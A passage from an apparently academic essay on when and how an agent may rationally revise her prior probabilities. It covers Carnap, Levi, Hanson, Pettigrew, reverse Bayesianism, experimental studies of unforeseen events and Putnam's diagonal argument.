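| Infinite (limiting case) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An agent who moves from λ = 3 to λ = 12 after six draws lowers her probability for blue from 0.56 to 0.44, although she has drawn no more balls. Because λ also determines the probabilities she would assign after any other sequence of draws, she has replaced her prior for the urn. Carnap regarded the choice of λ as a practical decision, to be judged by how well it suits a purpose rather than as true or false.

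The comparison with a car breaks down over performance. A driver can compare two cars without relying on either. An agent can likewise check how well each value of λ would have predicted the draws she has already seen, but she wants a method for the draws to come. Carnap saw the difficulty. As the 1956 note quotes him, an estimate of a method's future success makes sense only on the basis of some inductive method. If the agent uses λ = 3 to estimate how well λ = 12 will do, she relies on the method she is thinking of giving up. (Lewis's work on immodesty dealt with this same family of methods.)

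Carnap later withdrew from his 1952 position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think it better to choose a method on theoretical principles than in light of particular experiences. Isaac Levi read the later Carnap as holding that a mature agent keeps her method permanently, and considered this a serious mistake. In much of his work on probability, Levi tried to explain how an agent could change her method for a reason.

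### Levi's confirmational commitments

Levi distinguishes two things that together determine an agent's credences. One is her state of full belief, which contains everything she is certain of, including background theory as well as observations. The other is her confirmational commitment. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, defines this as a function C that assigns a set of permissible probability functions to each state of full belief K that she might be in:

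C(K) = the set of probability functions she may use if K is everything she is certain of.

Let K₀ be the beliefs of the agent with the coin before any toss, and K₃ the same beliefs together with the three heads. If her prior is exactly 0.9, C(K₀) contains one function, which gives "fair" a probability of 0.9, and C(K₃) contains one that gives it 0.61. If she regards every prior from 0.5 to 0.9 as permissible, the functions in C(K₀) give "fair" every probability in that range, and those in C(K₃) give it every probability from 0.15 to 0.61.

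Levi places four conditions on C:

- C(K) contains at least one function if K is consistent, and none if it is not.
- Every function in C(K) obeys the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to whatever follows from K.
- If two functions are permissible, so is any weighted average of them. (Some of Levi's colleagues reject this condition, and he says that his main points do not depend on it.)
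- For any y consistent with K, the functions that C assigns to "K and y" are the functions it assigns to K, conditioned on y.

Levi calls the last condition confirmational conditionalisation. It applies to an agent at a single time, whether or not she is about to learn anything. A commitment that gave "fair" a probability of 0.9 on K₀ and 0.15 on K₃ would violate it. The agent whom Lewis's bookmaker exploited had a commitment of this kind. Levi defends the condition using bets that, like the bookmaker's conditional bet, are called off in some outcomes. He argues that if an outcome makes no difference to an agent's choice, ruling it out should not change how she chooses.

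Most Bayesians use "conditionalisation" for a separate rule, which Levi calls temporal credal conditionalisation. If an agent's full beliefs grow from K to "K and y", her new set of probability functions should be her old set conditioned on y. This follows from confirmational conditionalisation only if she keeps the same commitment, and Levi denies that rationality requires her to. Suppose she starts with a commitment that gives "fair" a probability of 0.9 on K₀ and 0.61 on K₃. During the tosses she replaces it with one that gives 0.5 and 0.15, so her credence in "fair" goes from 0.9 to 0.15. She has broken the temporal rule, but her commitments before and after the change were both coherent.

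Levi's framework also covers an agent who gives up a certainty, which conditionalisation alone cannot do. If she comes to doubt her record of the third toss and goes back to being certain of only two heads, she moves from 0.61 to 0.74 under the same commitment.

For Levi, a commitment is an undertaking that an agent may fail to fulfil. The agent who saw two heads and miscalculated was still committed to a credence of 0.74, though her actual credence was 0.5. Someone whose credences shift after a blow to the head also keeps her commitment but stops fulfilling it. Levi recommends that such agents seek training, therapy or mechanical aids, as far as cost allows. Separating commitments from their fulfilment gives him a clear way to distinguish re-selection from error and drift, which an account that identifies standards with dispositions lacks.

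In *Degrees of Belief* (2005), Levi contrasts two attitudes an agent can take to her commitment. Under confirmational tenacity, she keeps it whatever happens. Under confirmational inertia, she keeps it until she has a good reason to change it, and needs no justification for keeping it until then. Levi thinks tenacity is especially hard for subjective Bayesians to defend. They allow one agent to start with a prior of 0.9 and another with an even prior, and expect each to recognise the other as rational. Tenacity would then forbid either agent from ever switching to a prior that both agree she could have started with.

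Inertia rules out the changes made by the agent who revised her prior on Tuesday and changed it back on Wednesday, because she had no reason for either. It permits a considered change only if there are good reasons for one. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, admits that if no such reasons exist, an agent who waits for one will keep her commitment forever, as tenacity requires.

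### Moving between precise priors

Suppose the agent with the prior of 0.9 meets someone with a prior of 0.5 and begins to wonder which of them is right. According to Levi, in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, the agent cannot justify going directly from one prior to the other. She begs the question whether she assesses the two priors by 0.9, which is now in question, or by 0.5, which she is supposed to be arguing for.

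Levi compares revising a prior with changing a full belief. Someone whose certainty in a claim is seriously challenged should first suspend judgement, and then inquire without assuming that the claim is true or that it is false. Levi argues that a precise credence is just as opinionated as a full belief, so there should be a way to suspend it too. An agent does this by adopting a set of probability functions that includes every candidate under discussion. A strict Bayesian, who insists on a single function at all times, cannot take this step. Levi concludes that anyone who wants priors to be revisable for good reasons must allow indeterminate credences.

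In the coin example, the agent would first widen her commitment to permit every prior from 0.5 to 0.9. After three heads, her credence in "fair" would be the range from 0.15 to 0.61. She could still make some decisions using Levi's rule, which says that an option is admissible if it is best according to at least one permissible probability function. If she is offered a choice between 10p in cash and a bet that pays £1 if the coin is fair, she should take the bet, because its expected value is at least 15p on every function in her set. If the cash offer is 70p, she should take the cash. If it is 40p, both options are admissible, and her credences do not determine which she should choose.

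Levi's argument and the argument from accuracy both start from the premise that an agent who judges by either prior will expect that prior to be more accurate. Defenders of a fixed prior take this as a reason for her to keep her current prior. Levi's argument implies that no such comparison could persuade anyone who was unsure which prior to use.

Levi's opponent can answer that widening the set of permitted priors also needs a justification, since an agent who trusts the prior of 0.9 has no reason to permit an alternative that she expects to be less accurate. Levi would agree that she needs a reason to widen the set. But he distinguishes a reason to doubt 0.9 from a reason to adopt 0.5, and this distinction is lost if she switches directly from one to the other. An agent who has only a reason to doubt 0.9 should be undecided between the two priors.

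It is less clear whether she must always pass through the undecided state. If a consideration favoured 0.5 by either standard, she could go straight there without begging the question. The requirement would also be a formality if she could widen her set and then narrow it to 0.5 a moment later because she liked that figure, so its force depends on what may narrow the set.

### What narrows the set

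More evidence can make the disagreement unimportant. After ten further heads, every prior from 0.5 to 0.9 would lead to a credence below 0.01 that the coin is fair. But the agent updates each prior separately, and the evidence never removes one from the set. If she had begun by permitting every prior between 0 and 1, her credences would still cover the whole range after any number of heads, and Levi points out that an experiment would then be useless to her.

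The philosopher Henry Kyburg thought that data could sometimes narrow even a completely indeterminate set. Levi discusses a case with two urns, C with 90 black balls and 10 white, and D with 10 black and 90 white. Someone draws a ball from one of them, and we have no idea which. The draw wins if it is a black ball from C or a white ball from D, so the chance of a win is 0.9 whichever urn it comes from. We then learn that the ball is black, which means it wins only if it came from C. Kyburg's rules now give a probability of 0.9 that the urn is C, although beforehand that probability was the whole interval from 0 to 1.

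An agent who started with a credence of 0.5 in C would arrive at 0.9, but one who started with 0.1 would arrive at 0.5. Kyburg's result therefore violates confirmational conditionalisation, and Levi thinks it offers something for nothing. In his view, the agent has to narrow her set of priors by deciding which ones suit the inquiry.

Levi's proposal for making that decision uses two quantities. M(h) measures how valuable it would be to the inquirer to be able to rule out hypothesis h, on a scale that adds up to 1 over all the hypotheses. The other quantity, q, is her boldness, a number from 0 to 1. She rejects h when

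her probability for h < q × M(h).

If an agent permits several probability functions, she rejects a hypothesis only when she should reject it under every one of them. Before the experiment, she should permit exactly those priors under which she would not already reject any hypothesis. The experiment can then count against any hypothesis, and she has not prejudged the result.

Suppose ruling out "fair" and ruling out "biased" would be equally valuable to her, so that M is 0.5 for each. The table shows how her boldness affects the result.

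| Boldness | Permissible priors for "fair" | Credence in "fair" after three heads | Heads in a row needed to reject "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.02 to 0.61 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.04 to 0.41 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.07 to 0.29 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 only | 0.15 | 1 |

An inquirer with a boldness of 0.4 cannot use the prior of 0.9. That prior gives "biased" a probability of 0.1, which is below her threshold of 0.2, so she would have to dismiss the biased hypothesis before anybody tossed the coin. She therefore has a reason to abandon 0.9 that does not assume the even prior is correct. The even prior is permissible at every level of boldness, but only a maximally bold inquirer ends up with it alone. Others end up with a range of priors and may keep that range, since Levi does not require anyone to return to a precise prior.

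The proposal makes an inquirer's priors depend on what she wants to find out. Levi accepts this, and says that stating the dependence openly lets inquirers keep any bias under critical control. At maximum boldness with M equal for both hypotheses, for example, she gets the same even prior as a principle of indifference would recommend, but she can see that it came from her interests. Levi is more concerned that she may need a lot of data to reject anything, because for each hypothesis the set contains a prior that makes that hypothesis very probable. At a boldness of 0.2, she needs eight heads in a row. He suggests that capping the most extreme priors would help.

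Levi designed this rule for people planning an experiment, and it is harder to apply once the results are in. The agent in the example has already seen three heads, and she may now reject "fair" with a boldness of 0.6 but not with 0.4. If she chooses her boldness after seeing the tosses, she can therefore choose her conclusion too. Her reasons for choosing a value would have to be ones she could have given before the first toss.

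His clearest example of a reason for change is joint inquiry. Two people with the priors of 0.9 and 0.5 want to investigate the coin together. Each widens her commitment to include the other's. They agree on what they want to know and how bold to be, then narrow the shared set before collecting data. Both have an obvious reason to open the question, and neither has to accept the other's prior first. An agent who doubts her own prior could treat her old and new opinions the same way, as long as the doubts have some basis.

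### Gärdenfors's criticism

Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher known for his work on belief change, criticised this division of the agent's state into two parts in a 1987 review. Levi had written that people should not alter their confirmational commitments without good reason, and Gärdenfors took him to mean that such changes are exceptional. Levi replies in his 1999 paper that nobody should change a full belief without good reason either, yet people change their full beliefs all the time. In his view, commitments often need critical review.

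Gärdenfors also proposed to do without a separate state of full belief. On this proposal, an agent fully believes whatever she assigns probability 1, so her credences determine her full beliefs. If this were right, Levi could not treat credences and full beliefs as separate components that change independently.

Levi replies that an agent may give a claim probability 1 and still regard its denial as possible, but an agent who fully believes a claim does not regard its denial as possible. Suppose someone will toss a coin until it lands heads. The probability that the game ends after finitely many tosses is 1, but it might go on for ever. Levi concedes that one could recover full beliefs from credences by starting with conditional probabilities, as de Finetti did, and counting a proposition as possible if the agent has probabilities conditional on it. He still prefers to distinguish full beliefs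 from credences, because full beliefs are true or false and a commitment is neither. An agent risks error when she adds a full belief, whereas adopting a new prior risks error only in the beliefs it may later lead her to form.

Levi's scheme has a place for Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, contrary to a further complaint. An agent who follows the rule, as in the earlier case of the toss seen in poor light, becomes certain of nothing new. Her full beliefs therefore stay the same, so Levi classifies the change as one in her commitment, even though she seems to keep her old prior.

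Levi does not recommend the rule. If the agent can say what she saw, for instance that the coin looked like heads, she can become certain of that and conditionalise on it, and her commitment need not change. If she cannot say what she saw, she cannot check whether the change was justified. This objection seems too strong as a criticism of perception, since people often recognise a face without being able to say how. But it does explain why Levi requires that a good reason for changing a prior be one the agent can examine.

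### Simplicity and unification

Meacham lists changes in the desiderata of theory choice among the main complaints against conditionalisation. In his example, an agent comes to value unification over simplicity. Suppose, with illustrative figures added here, that she started with credence 0.75 in the simple theory and 0.25 in the unified one. The theories predict the evidence equally well, so nothing she has learned has changed these credences. After her change of mind, she would like to reverse them.

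On Levi's account, she should first permit the whole range from 0.25 to 0.75 for each theory. Meanwhile, she has no view about which theory is more probable, which seems a reasonable description of a scientist reconsidering what makes a theory credible. She then needs something to narrow the range, and the evidence about the two theories cannot do it.

If she values unification because she thinks unified theories are more often true, she could look at how often they have survived later tests in the history of science, compared with simple ones. That record would be relevant under either set of standards, so it could support a change without begging the question. But the record is also evidence, so if her original prior already took account of how well each virtue indicates truth, she could learn from the record by conditionalising and would not need a new prior.

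She may instead value unified theories because they explain more or are more useful to work with. This gives her a reason to hope that the unified theory is true, or to spend more time on it, but no reason to think it more probable. In Levi's framework, such a preference can change M, the value she places on ruling a theory out, without raising her credence in the theory. If she now values the unified theory more, ruling it out is worth less to her, so she will keep it under consideration at credences that would previously have led her to rule it out.

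In the remaining case, she has no new facts and wants the same things as before, but on reflection she judges that unification is the better sign of truth. Philosophers who believe that priors can rationally change often have such reflection in mind. Reflection can give her reasons she can examine. She may notice that the "simple" theory looks simple only in one notation, which would trouble her even by her old standards. If she can say only that her judgement has shifted, she has no reason yet by Levi's test. A permissivist could add that her old weighting was as acceptable as the new one, which makes it even harder to explain why she should give it up.

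### Learning where a prior came from

Facts about how an agent came to have her prior might trouble her whichever standards she applies. In a case from the previous section, a scientist tosses a coin to decide whether a child will grow up with the prior of 0.9 or the even one. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a condition that bears on such cases in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). He supposes that an agent has a pre-prior as well as a prior. The pre-prior is a probability function that covers ordinary events and also the various priors that she and other people might have ended up with. The agent is pre-rational if, for every event H,

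her pre-prior in H, given the priors that everyone received = her prior in H.

If she started from the pre-prior and then learned which priors people had, she should arrive at her actual prior.

Suppose the scientist's toss gives her an equal chance of either prior, and that she would be pre-rational with either one. Her pre-prior in "fair" must then be 0.9 given that she receives the first and 0.5 given that she receives the second, which averages 0.7. This makes her more likely to receive the prior of 0.9 if the coin she will watch is fair (0.45/0.7, or about 0.64) than if it is biased (0.05/0.3, or about 0.17). But the scientist's toss is independent of that coin, so both figures should be 0.5. She therefore can't be pre-rational in both cases. If her pre-prior is 0.9, for example, she is pre-rational if she receives the prior of 0.9 but not if she receives the prior of 0.5.

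Pre-rationality requires an agent to think that her prior would have been different only if the facts it concerns had also been likely to be different. A prior shaped by evolution or acquired from a well-informed teacher might meet this requirement, but one that depended on an unrelated coin toss generally would not.

Hanson's title comes from what the condition implies about disagreement. Suppose two pre-rational people have the same pre-prior, and so agree, among other things, about how their priors arose. Conditional on the priors the two received, this pre-prior gives a single probability for H. The condition makes each person's prior for H equal to that probability, so their priors must be the same. Pre-rational people with different priors must therefore have different pre-priors, and Hanson concludes that they disagree about where their priors came from.

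Hanson's condition can cast doubt on a prior and also identify a replacement. If the agent's pre-prior in "fair" is 0.7 and she learns that an unrelated toss determined her prior, she should adopt 0.7 whichever prior she received. Updating again on the three heads then gives her a credence of 0.29 in "fair". But nobody starts life with a pre-prior, and if she works one out as an adult, she uses judgement that developed under the prior she is questioning. The pre-prior would also have its own origin, and she could ask whether that origin was any better. The condition is most useful when an agent is more confident about how people come to have their priors than she is about the disputed question.

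In *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, Levinstein (2015) proposes, more optimistically, that an agent may treat her attraction to a prior as evidence that it is accurate. He arrives at this while defending permissivism against an argument that it collapses. The argument assumes that at least one possible agent ought to adopt any prior she learns is rational, after updating it on her evidence and on the fact that it is rational. Suppose this agent learns first that the prior of 0.9 is rational and then that the even prior is. She adopts the 0.9 prior and updates it on the news about the even prior. If she learns the same two facts in the opposite order, she adopts the even prior and updates it on the news about the 0.9 prior. The order should make no difference, so the two priors must give the same results once an agent using either knows that both are rational. Permissivism would then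 hold only among people who did not know which priors were rational.

Levinstein responds by appealing to a further fact, that a particular rational person was drawn to one of the priors. Some gamblers are good at picking horses but can't explain how they do it. Similarly, two weather forecasters may look at the same data and settle on probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, and one may reliably do better even though neither has an argument for the exact figure. If such hunches tend to be accurate, an agent has some reason to prefer the prior that appeals to her over a rational prior picked at random.

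Levinstein also describes two children, Max and Eve, who bet their lunch money on how people and objects will behave. Max was born with the uniquely rational prior. Eve was born with strong, unjustified opinions that evolution has made accurate. They share all their evidence, and Eve keeps winning. Levinstein thinks Max should defer to her more and more, because her record shows that her opinions are somehow connected with how the world is. But Max does not need a new prior to do this, since he can learn from her record by conditionalising.

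On this proposal, the discovery that somebody chose an agent's prior at random is damaging because it removes the evidence she thought she had. Her attraction to 0.9 now shows only how the scientist's toss landed. Levinstein agrees that she would have no reason left to prefer her prior to other rational ones. He also admits that he has only partly defended the claim that attraction is normally evidence. The claim seems plausible for a forecaster who gets frequent feedback, but much less so for someone choosing between interpretations of quantum mechanics, where nobody has a record of success.

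The proposal can support changing a prior as well as keeping one. Suppose the agent was drawn to 0.9 when she was young and is now drawn to 0.5. If the first attraction was evidence, so is the second, and she may have reason to give it more weight because she has handled many more coins since. Before acting on the new attraction, she should check its source. If 0.5 began to appeal to her only after she saw three heads, the tosses may have produced the attraction. Updating on them again from the 0.5 prior would then count them twice.

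## Hypotheses that the prior left out

An agent may also come to doubt her prior because she hears of a hypothesis that it left out. The agent in the earlier example from Meacham had divided all her credence between two theories, T (0.4) and U (0.6), when she heard of a third, V, that is incompatible with both. Conditionalising can never give V any credence, however plausible V is and whatever evidence she gets later.

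For any evidence E, her credence in V given E is the probability of "V and E" divided by the probability of E. If she gave V a probability of 0, "V and E" also has probability 0, because it cannot be more probable than V. Her credence in V therefore stays at 0, even if V predicted E exactly and both T and U made E very unlikely. If she had never thought of V, she has no probability for "V and E", so the formula gives no value.

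Those who treat conditionalisation as an ideal can reply that an ideal agent would be aware of every possible theory. Meacham finds it unclear how the agent in his example falls short of an ideal, since she has obeyed the laws of probability and made no mistake in updating. The reply also implies that she corrected an error when she discovered V, whereas some philosophers want to say that she was rational both before and after. Those philosophers need to explain where her credence in V comes from. She might have kept some credence in reserve, might follow a second rule for adding hypotheses, or might choose a new ur-prior that includes V.

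### Keeping credence in reserve

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that an agent give some credence to a "catch-all" hypothesis that none of the theories proposed so far is true. When a new theory appears, she can take its credence from the catch-all. The agent with the coin might begin with 0.81 for "fair", 0.09 for "biased" and 0.10 for "something else". If somebody then suggests that the coin has heads on both sides, she could move 0.06 to that hypothesis and leave 0.04 for "something else".

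A reserve protects the agent in Meacham's example from bets that together can lose her money but never make her any. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, describes the problem using an argument that goes back to Shimony. With credences of 0.4 in T and 0.6 in U, she will pay 40p for a bet that returns £1 if T is true and 60p for one that returns £1 if U is true. She gets her £1 back if either theory is true and loses it if V is. Pettigrew considers a possible loss with no possible gain slightly less compelling than a guaranteed loss, but it still gives her a reason to change her credences once she has heard of V.

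To update on three heads, the agent needs a probability for three heads given the catch-all, "something else", which makes no predictions. Her credence in "fair" will be 0.61 if she sets this probability at 0 and 0.38 if she sets it at 1. She can still compare the hypotheses she knows about, because "fair" remains about one and a half times as probable as "biased" whatever value she picks. But she has no principled way to decide how probable either of them is. Her prior also doesn't determine how much of the reserve a new theory should receive, so she has to make a fresh judgement each time.

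### Reverse Bayesianism

An agent who kept nothing in reserve could use a separate rule for adding hypotheses. The best-known candidate comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. When she becomes aware of a new possibility, they propose, the ratios among her old credences should stay the same:

new credence in T / new credence in U = old credence in T / old credence in U.

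If V receives credence v, she multiplies each of her old credences by 1 − v.

| Credence given to V | Credence in T | Credence in U |
|---|---|---|
| Before hearing of V | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

This rule adds possibilities and scales down the existing ones, the reverse of conditionalisation. If the agent later learned that V was false, conditionalising would return her credences to 0.4 and 0.6 from any row of the table.

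Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences, much as other economists derive Bayes' rule from dynamic consistency. They construct the possible states of the world from acts and consequences, with each state assigning one consequence to every act. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each original state splits in two.

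Their central axiom for new consequences is that discovering one should not change how the agent ranks two acts that differ only in the old states. They also assume that she maximises expected utility and that her attitude to risk stays the same. Together, these assumptions imply that the ratio between the probabilities of any two old states must stay the same. When she discovers a new act, each old state splits into a pair of new ones, and a parallel axiom preserves the ratio between the pairs' total probabilities.

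The theory also covers possibilities that an agent had considered but given probability zero. In one of Karni and Vierø's examples, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They did not realise that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls were spreading yellow fever. Someone who had assigned probability zero to any link between the water and the fever could not have learned of it by conditionalising.

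The rule doesn't determine v. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial prior either. The comparison is fair, but it also means that the agent faces a small version of the problem of choosing a prior each time she encounters a new theory. Karni and Vierø (2014) later model an agent who expects that she may discover things she cannot yet imagine and has beliefs about how likely this is. Her position is similar to that of someone with a catch-all.

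### Hypotheses that affect the old ones unequally

Keeping the ratios fixed seems right when the new theory has nothing to do with the choice between the old ones. Anna Mahtani devised a case, which Pettigrew discusses, where fixed ratios give the wrong result. A guest in a flat hears singing from the shower. Her credence is 1/2 that the singer is the landlord and 1/2 that it is her friend Bob, a tenant, so her credence that a tenant is singing is also 1/2. She then realizes that there may be another tenant. If all the old ratios stay fixed, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally probable, which leaves no credence for the other tenant being the singer.

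She can avoid this by applying the rule only to the most specific, mutually exclusive hypotheses she had considered, "landlord" and "Bob". She can then give 1/3 to each of the three people. This version is closer to what Karni and Vierø proposed, but Pettigrew has a counterexample to it as well. In his example, someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics gives credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks this person could reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, as they would have done had they known about all four from the start. "Liberal" would then be twice as probable as "conservative", although the two were equally probable before.

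A defender of the rule may object that the new labels only subdivide an old category. Pettigrew replies that political labels have no fixed hierarchy that credences must respect. His example still depends on dividing credence equally among whatever positions one has heard of, and the results vary with how those positions are classified. Someone who had based her credences on opinion polls would have no reason to raise her credence in "liberal".

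The coin example gives a counterexample that does not depend on equal division. Suppose that after three heads the agent hears that some people can toss a fair coin so that it always lands heads, and that the trick does not work with biased coins. If she had known this at the start, she would have expected one fair coin in ten to be tossed this way.

| Hypothesis | Revised prior | Probability of three heads | Credence after three heads |
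|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, ordinary tosses | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.38 |
| Fair coin, trick tosses | 0.09 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Biased coin | 0.10 | 0.729 | 0.28 |

Her credence that the coin is fair should now be 0.72 instead of 0.61, although she has seen no more tosses. The odds of "fair" against "biased" have risen from about 1.5 to about 2.6, because the trick gives a fair coin another way of producing the heads she saw. A defender might reply that by "fair" she meant "fair and tossed in the ordinary way", and that the rule preserves the ratio between that hypothesis and "biased". This reply implies that hearing about a trick that needs a fair coin should have lowered her initial credence that the coin was biased, and it is hard to see why it should.

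In this example the agent chooses a new ur-prior over the enlarged set of hypotheses and applies it to all her evidence. This approach also lets a new theory gain support from facts she already knew. Meacham discusses general relativity, which explained a long-known feature of Mercury's orbit. Einstein considered this powerful evidence for the theory. But an astronomer already certain of that feature could not raise her credence in the theory by conditionalising on the feature again. If she had not previously thought of the theory, Meacham treats this as the same problem that V presents. With a new ur-prior, she can give the theory an initial credence and then count the orbit in its favour.

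To avoid counting the evidence twice, she has to estimate that initial credence as if she did not know it, which is not easy. Suppose the agent with the coin hears, after three heads, that the coin might be two-headed. If she gives this hypothesis an initial credence of only 0.02, updating on the three tosses raises it to 0.10.

### How far the arguments for conditionalising apply

Pettigrew examines what six arguments for conditionalising imply for an agent who thinks of something new. In some of them, the agent compares plans for updating by their expected utility or, as in Greaves and Wallace's argument, by their expected accuracy. This requires a probability for each thing she might learn. She can't have such probabilities for hypotheses she hasn't yet thought of, because she would have to think of them first. These arguments therefore don't restrict how she responds when she thinks of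 one.

Arguments like Lewis's, which rely on sure losses, do slightly better. They require the agent's present credences to be a weighted average of the credences she might move to. Suppose she has credence 0.5 that Jan is on the left. She may plan to raise it to 0.9 if she discovers a distinction within the left, as long as she would lower it to 0.1 if she discovered one within the right. Neither change makes much sense, but the two balance. Almost any change would pass this test if the agent also planned a change that balances it, and an agent who has made no plan can always be credited with one that does this.

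Gallow's argument concerns which credences the agent should choose at the time, so it does not require a plan. If a new distinction merely divides an old hypothesis, her old credences still have the highest expected accuracy when she uses them to calculate it, and she should keep them. Pettigrew considers this too strict because it would rule out the move to 1/4 in Jan's case. If the new hypothesis lies outside all the old ones, as V does, her old credences do not cover every possibility, so she cannot use them to calculate expected accuracy. She therefore cannot use the argument to choose her credences.

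Pettigrew concludes that our response to new hypotheses is less often tightly constrained than our response to new evidence. On his view, the arguments for conditionalising apply to an agent only while her prior has authority for her. Because he assumes permissivism, this authority cannot come from her prior being the only rational one. It depends on her continuing to see the world through that prior, which no norm requires. Illness, grief or reflection on how arbitrary her starting point was may lead her to distance herself from her prior.

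New hypotheses often undermine the authority of an agent's prior, because she realises that she would have chosen a different one if she had known of them. New evidence seldom does this, because she has usually considered in advance that she might receive it. The prior also usually loses authority only on questions related to the new hypothesis. Someone who learns of a political position she hadn't considered may rethink her beliefs about Jan's politics, but she has no reason to revise her estimate of how many white rhinos are left.

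Without a norm for when a prior loses its authority, an agent may also abandon her prior when she has neither new evidence nor a new hypothesis. Pettigrew considers the objection that such a change makes her less accurate overall than she could have been. Suppose her credence that a coin is fair moves from 0.61 on Monday to 0.15 on Tuesday. If she had held 0.38 on both days, her total Brier penalty would have been about 0.21 lower, whether or not the coin is fair. Pettigrew answers that on Tuesday she can no longer choose what to believe on Monday. She can only stay at 0.61 or move, and neither is certain to be more accurate.

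This answer is correct about Tuesday's choice, but it gives Pettigrew no objection to an agent who switches priors every day. Levi's requirement of a good reason would prohibit her switching while still allowing many changes prompted by new hypotheses. Unlike an agent who has merely stopped seeing the world through her prior, an agent who hears about the trick toss can explain, by standards she already accepted, why her old prior was inadequate.

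### Experiments on unforeseen events

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people keep the old ratios. Their first experiment involved 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. Each watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 and 36 worth 190, and then estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then revealed a second urn with 15 balls of a new value, either 15 or 375, and emptied it into the first. The students gave new estimates. A payment scheme rewarded them for honest estimates.

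The experimenters used two versions of the experiment to surprise the students without deceiving them. In one, they truthfully told the students that the original urn held exactly two prizes and did not mention that this might change, but the new balls could not affect the payment for that urn. In the other, the new balls affected payments at once, but the students knew in advance that somebody might add them.

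The students lowered their estimates for both old prizes but, on average, barely changed the ratio between them. The true ratio was 0.67, and the average change in each of the four groups was between −0.04 and 0.02. The shift was statistically significant only in the group that had received the warning and then saw the high-value prize. Of the 100 students in that group, 61 moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other.

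The students' estimates did not have to add up to 1, so they could have reserved some probability for prizes they had not seen, in something like a catch-all hypothesis. Few did so of their own accord. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students reserved none, including most of those who knew that new balls might appear. Afterwards, the number who reserved some rose from 10 to 44.

In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns with two to four colours. After each draw, they estimated the probability of every colour seen so far and, separately, of a colour not yet seen. After Becker and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, the ratios again showed no significant change when a third or fourth colour appeared. However, many students left all their estimates unchanged, possibly because the software had a button that refilled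 their previous answers. Students reserved less probability for unseen colours as they drew more marbles. When a new colour appeared, they tended to give the possibilities they could now name more probability than they had reserved for them.

These results show less about reverse Bayesianism than they may seem to. Adding new balls to an urn does not change the number of old ones, so the old ratio is clearly still correct. The first experiment therefore tested people only on a case where the new possibility affects the old ones equally, and could not show what they would do in a case like the trick toss.

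In a later version of the research, *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2024) report that people do not systematically depart from the old ratios when the new situation contains elements of the old one. If a complete change of regime is possible, however, they eventually abandon their old model for a very different one. This fits Pettigrew's suggestion that people give up a prior when they no longer trust the picture behind it, but it does not establish that they are right to do so or that they do so at the right time.

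### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued, against Carnap, that no prior an agent could compute would be broad enough to leave nothing out. If he is right, an agent can't avoid all these difficulties by starting with an all-inclusive prior. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, presents the argument as a conflict between two demands on a method of prediction. The method should eventually detect any pattern that a computer program could generate, and a computer program should be able to carry it out.

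Given any computable method, one can construct a pattern that defeats it:

1. Use the method to calculate the probability of heads on the first toss. If it is above 0.5, let the first toss be tails. Otherwise let it be heads.
2. Calculate the probability of heads on the second toss, given the first result, and choose the second result in the same way.
3. Continue like this for every later toss.

A program can generate this sequence because it can carry out the method. But the method never gives the next result a probability above 0.5, however much of the sequence it is given.

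For the agent who considers only a fair coin and one biased towards heads, the defeating sequence is tails every time. After a thousand tails she is almost certain that the coin is fair, but she still thinks heads very slightly more likely on the next toss. She can fix this by adding the hypothesis that the coin has two tails. If she gives it a prior probability of 0.01 and scales the others down to 0.891 and 0.099, she will soon learn to expect tails. But the same construction produces a new sequence, which goes tails, heads, and then tails for ever. The single head rules out the two-tailed coin and leaves her with the two hypotheses she started with.

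Carnap thought that patterns of this sort did not matter. One of Putnam's examples was a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions in a series are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would take it seriously. Putnam answered that scientists could discover such a law if it were true, so an adequate account of their reasoning should allow for it.

Putnam also believed that the argument did not defeat another method, in which scientists propose hypotheses over time and at each stage accept the earliest one that fits the data. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, the scientists will eventually accept it and keep it. Sterkenburg argues that this gives the method no advantage over a Bayesian one. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the program and the method together make a computable method, and the construction defeats it too. If the hypotheses come from some other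 source, such as scientists' imagination, a Bayesian can use that source as well. For every computable pattern, there is a computable prior that would learn it.

The diagonal argument bears on whether a prior should stay fixed, but it does not favour a rival method over Bayesian reasoning. An agent with a computable prior will never learn certain patterns if she only conditionalises. She could learn any one of them with a different prior, but in the middle of an inquiry that means changing priors. Changing them by a fixed program would not help in the end, because her prior and the program would again amount to a single computable method. She gains something only if new hypotheses reach her from outside that method, and the one she needs may not be among them.

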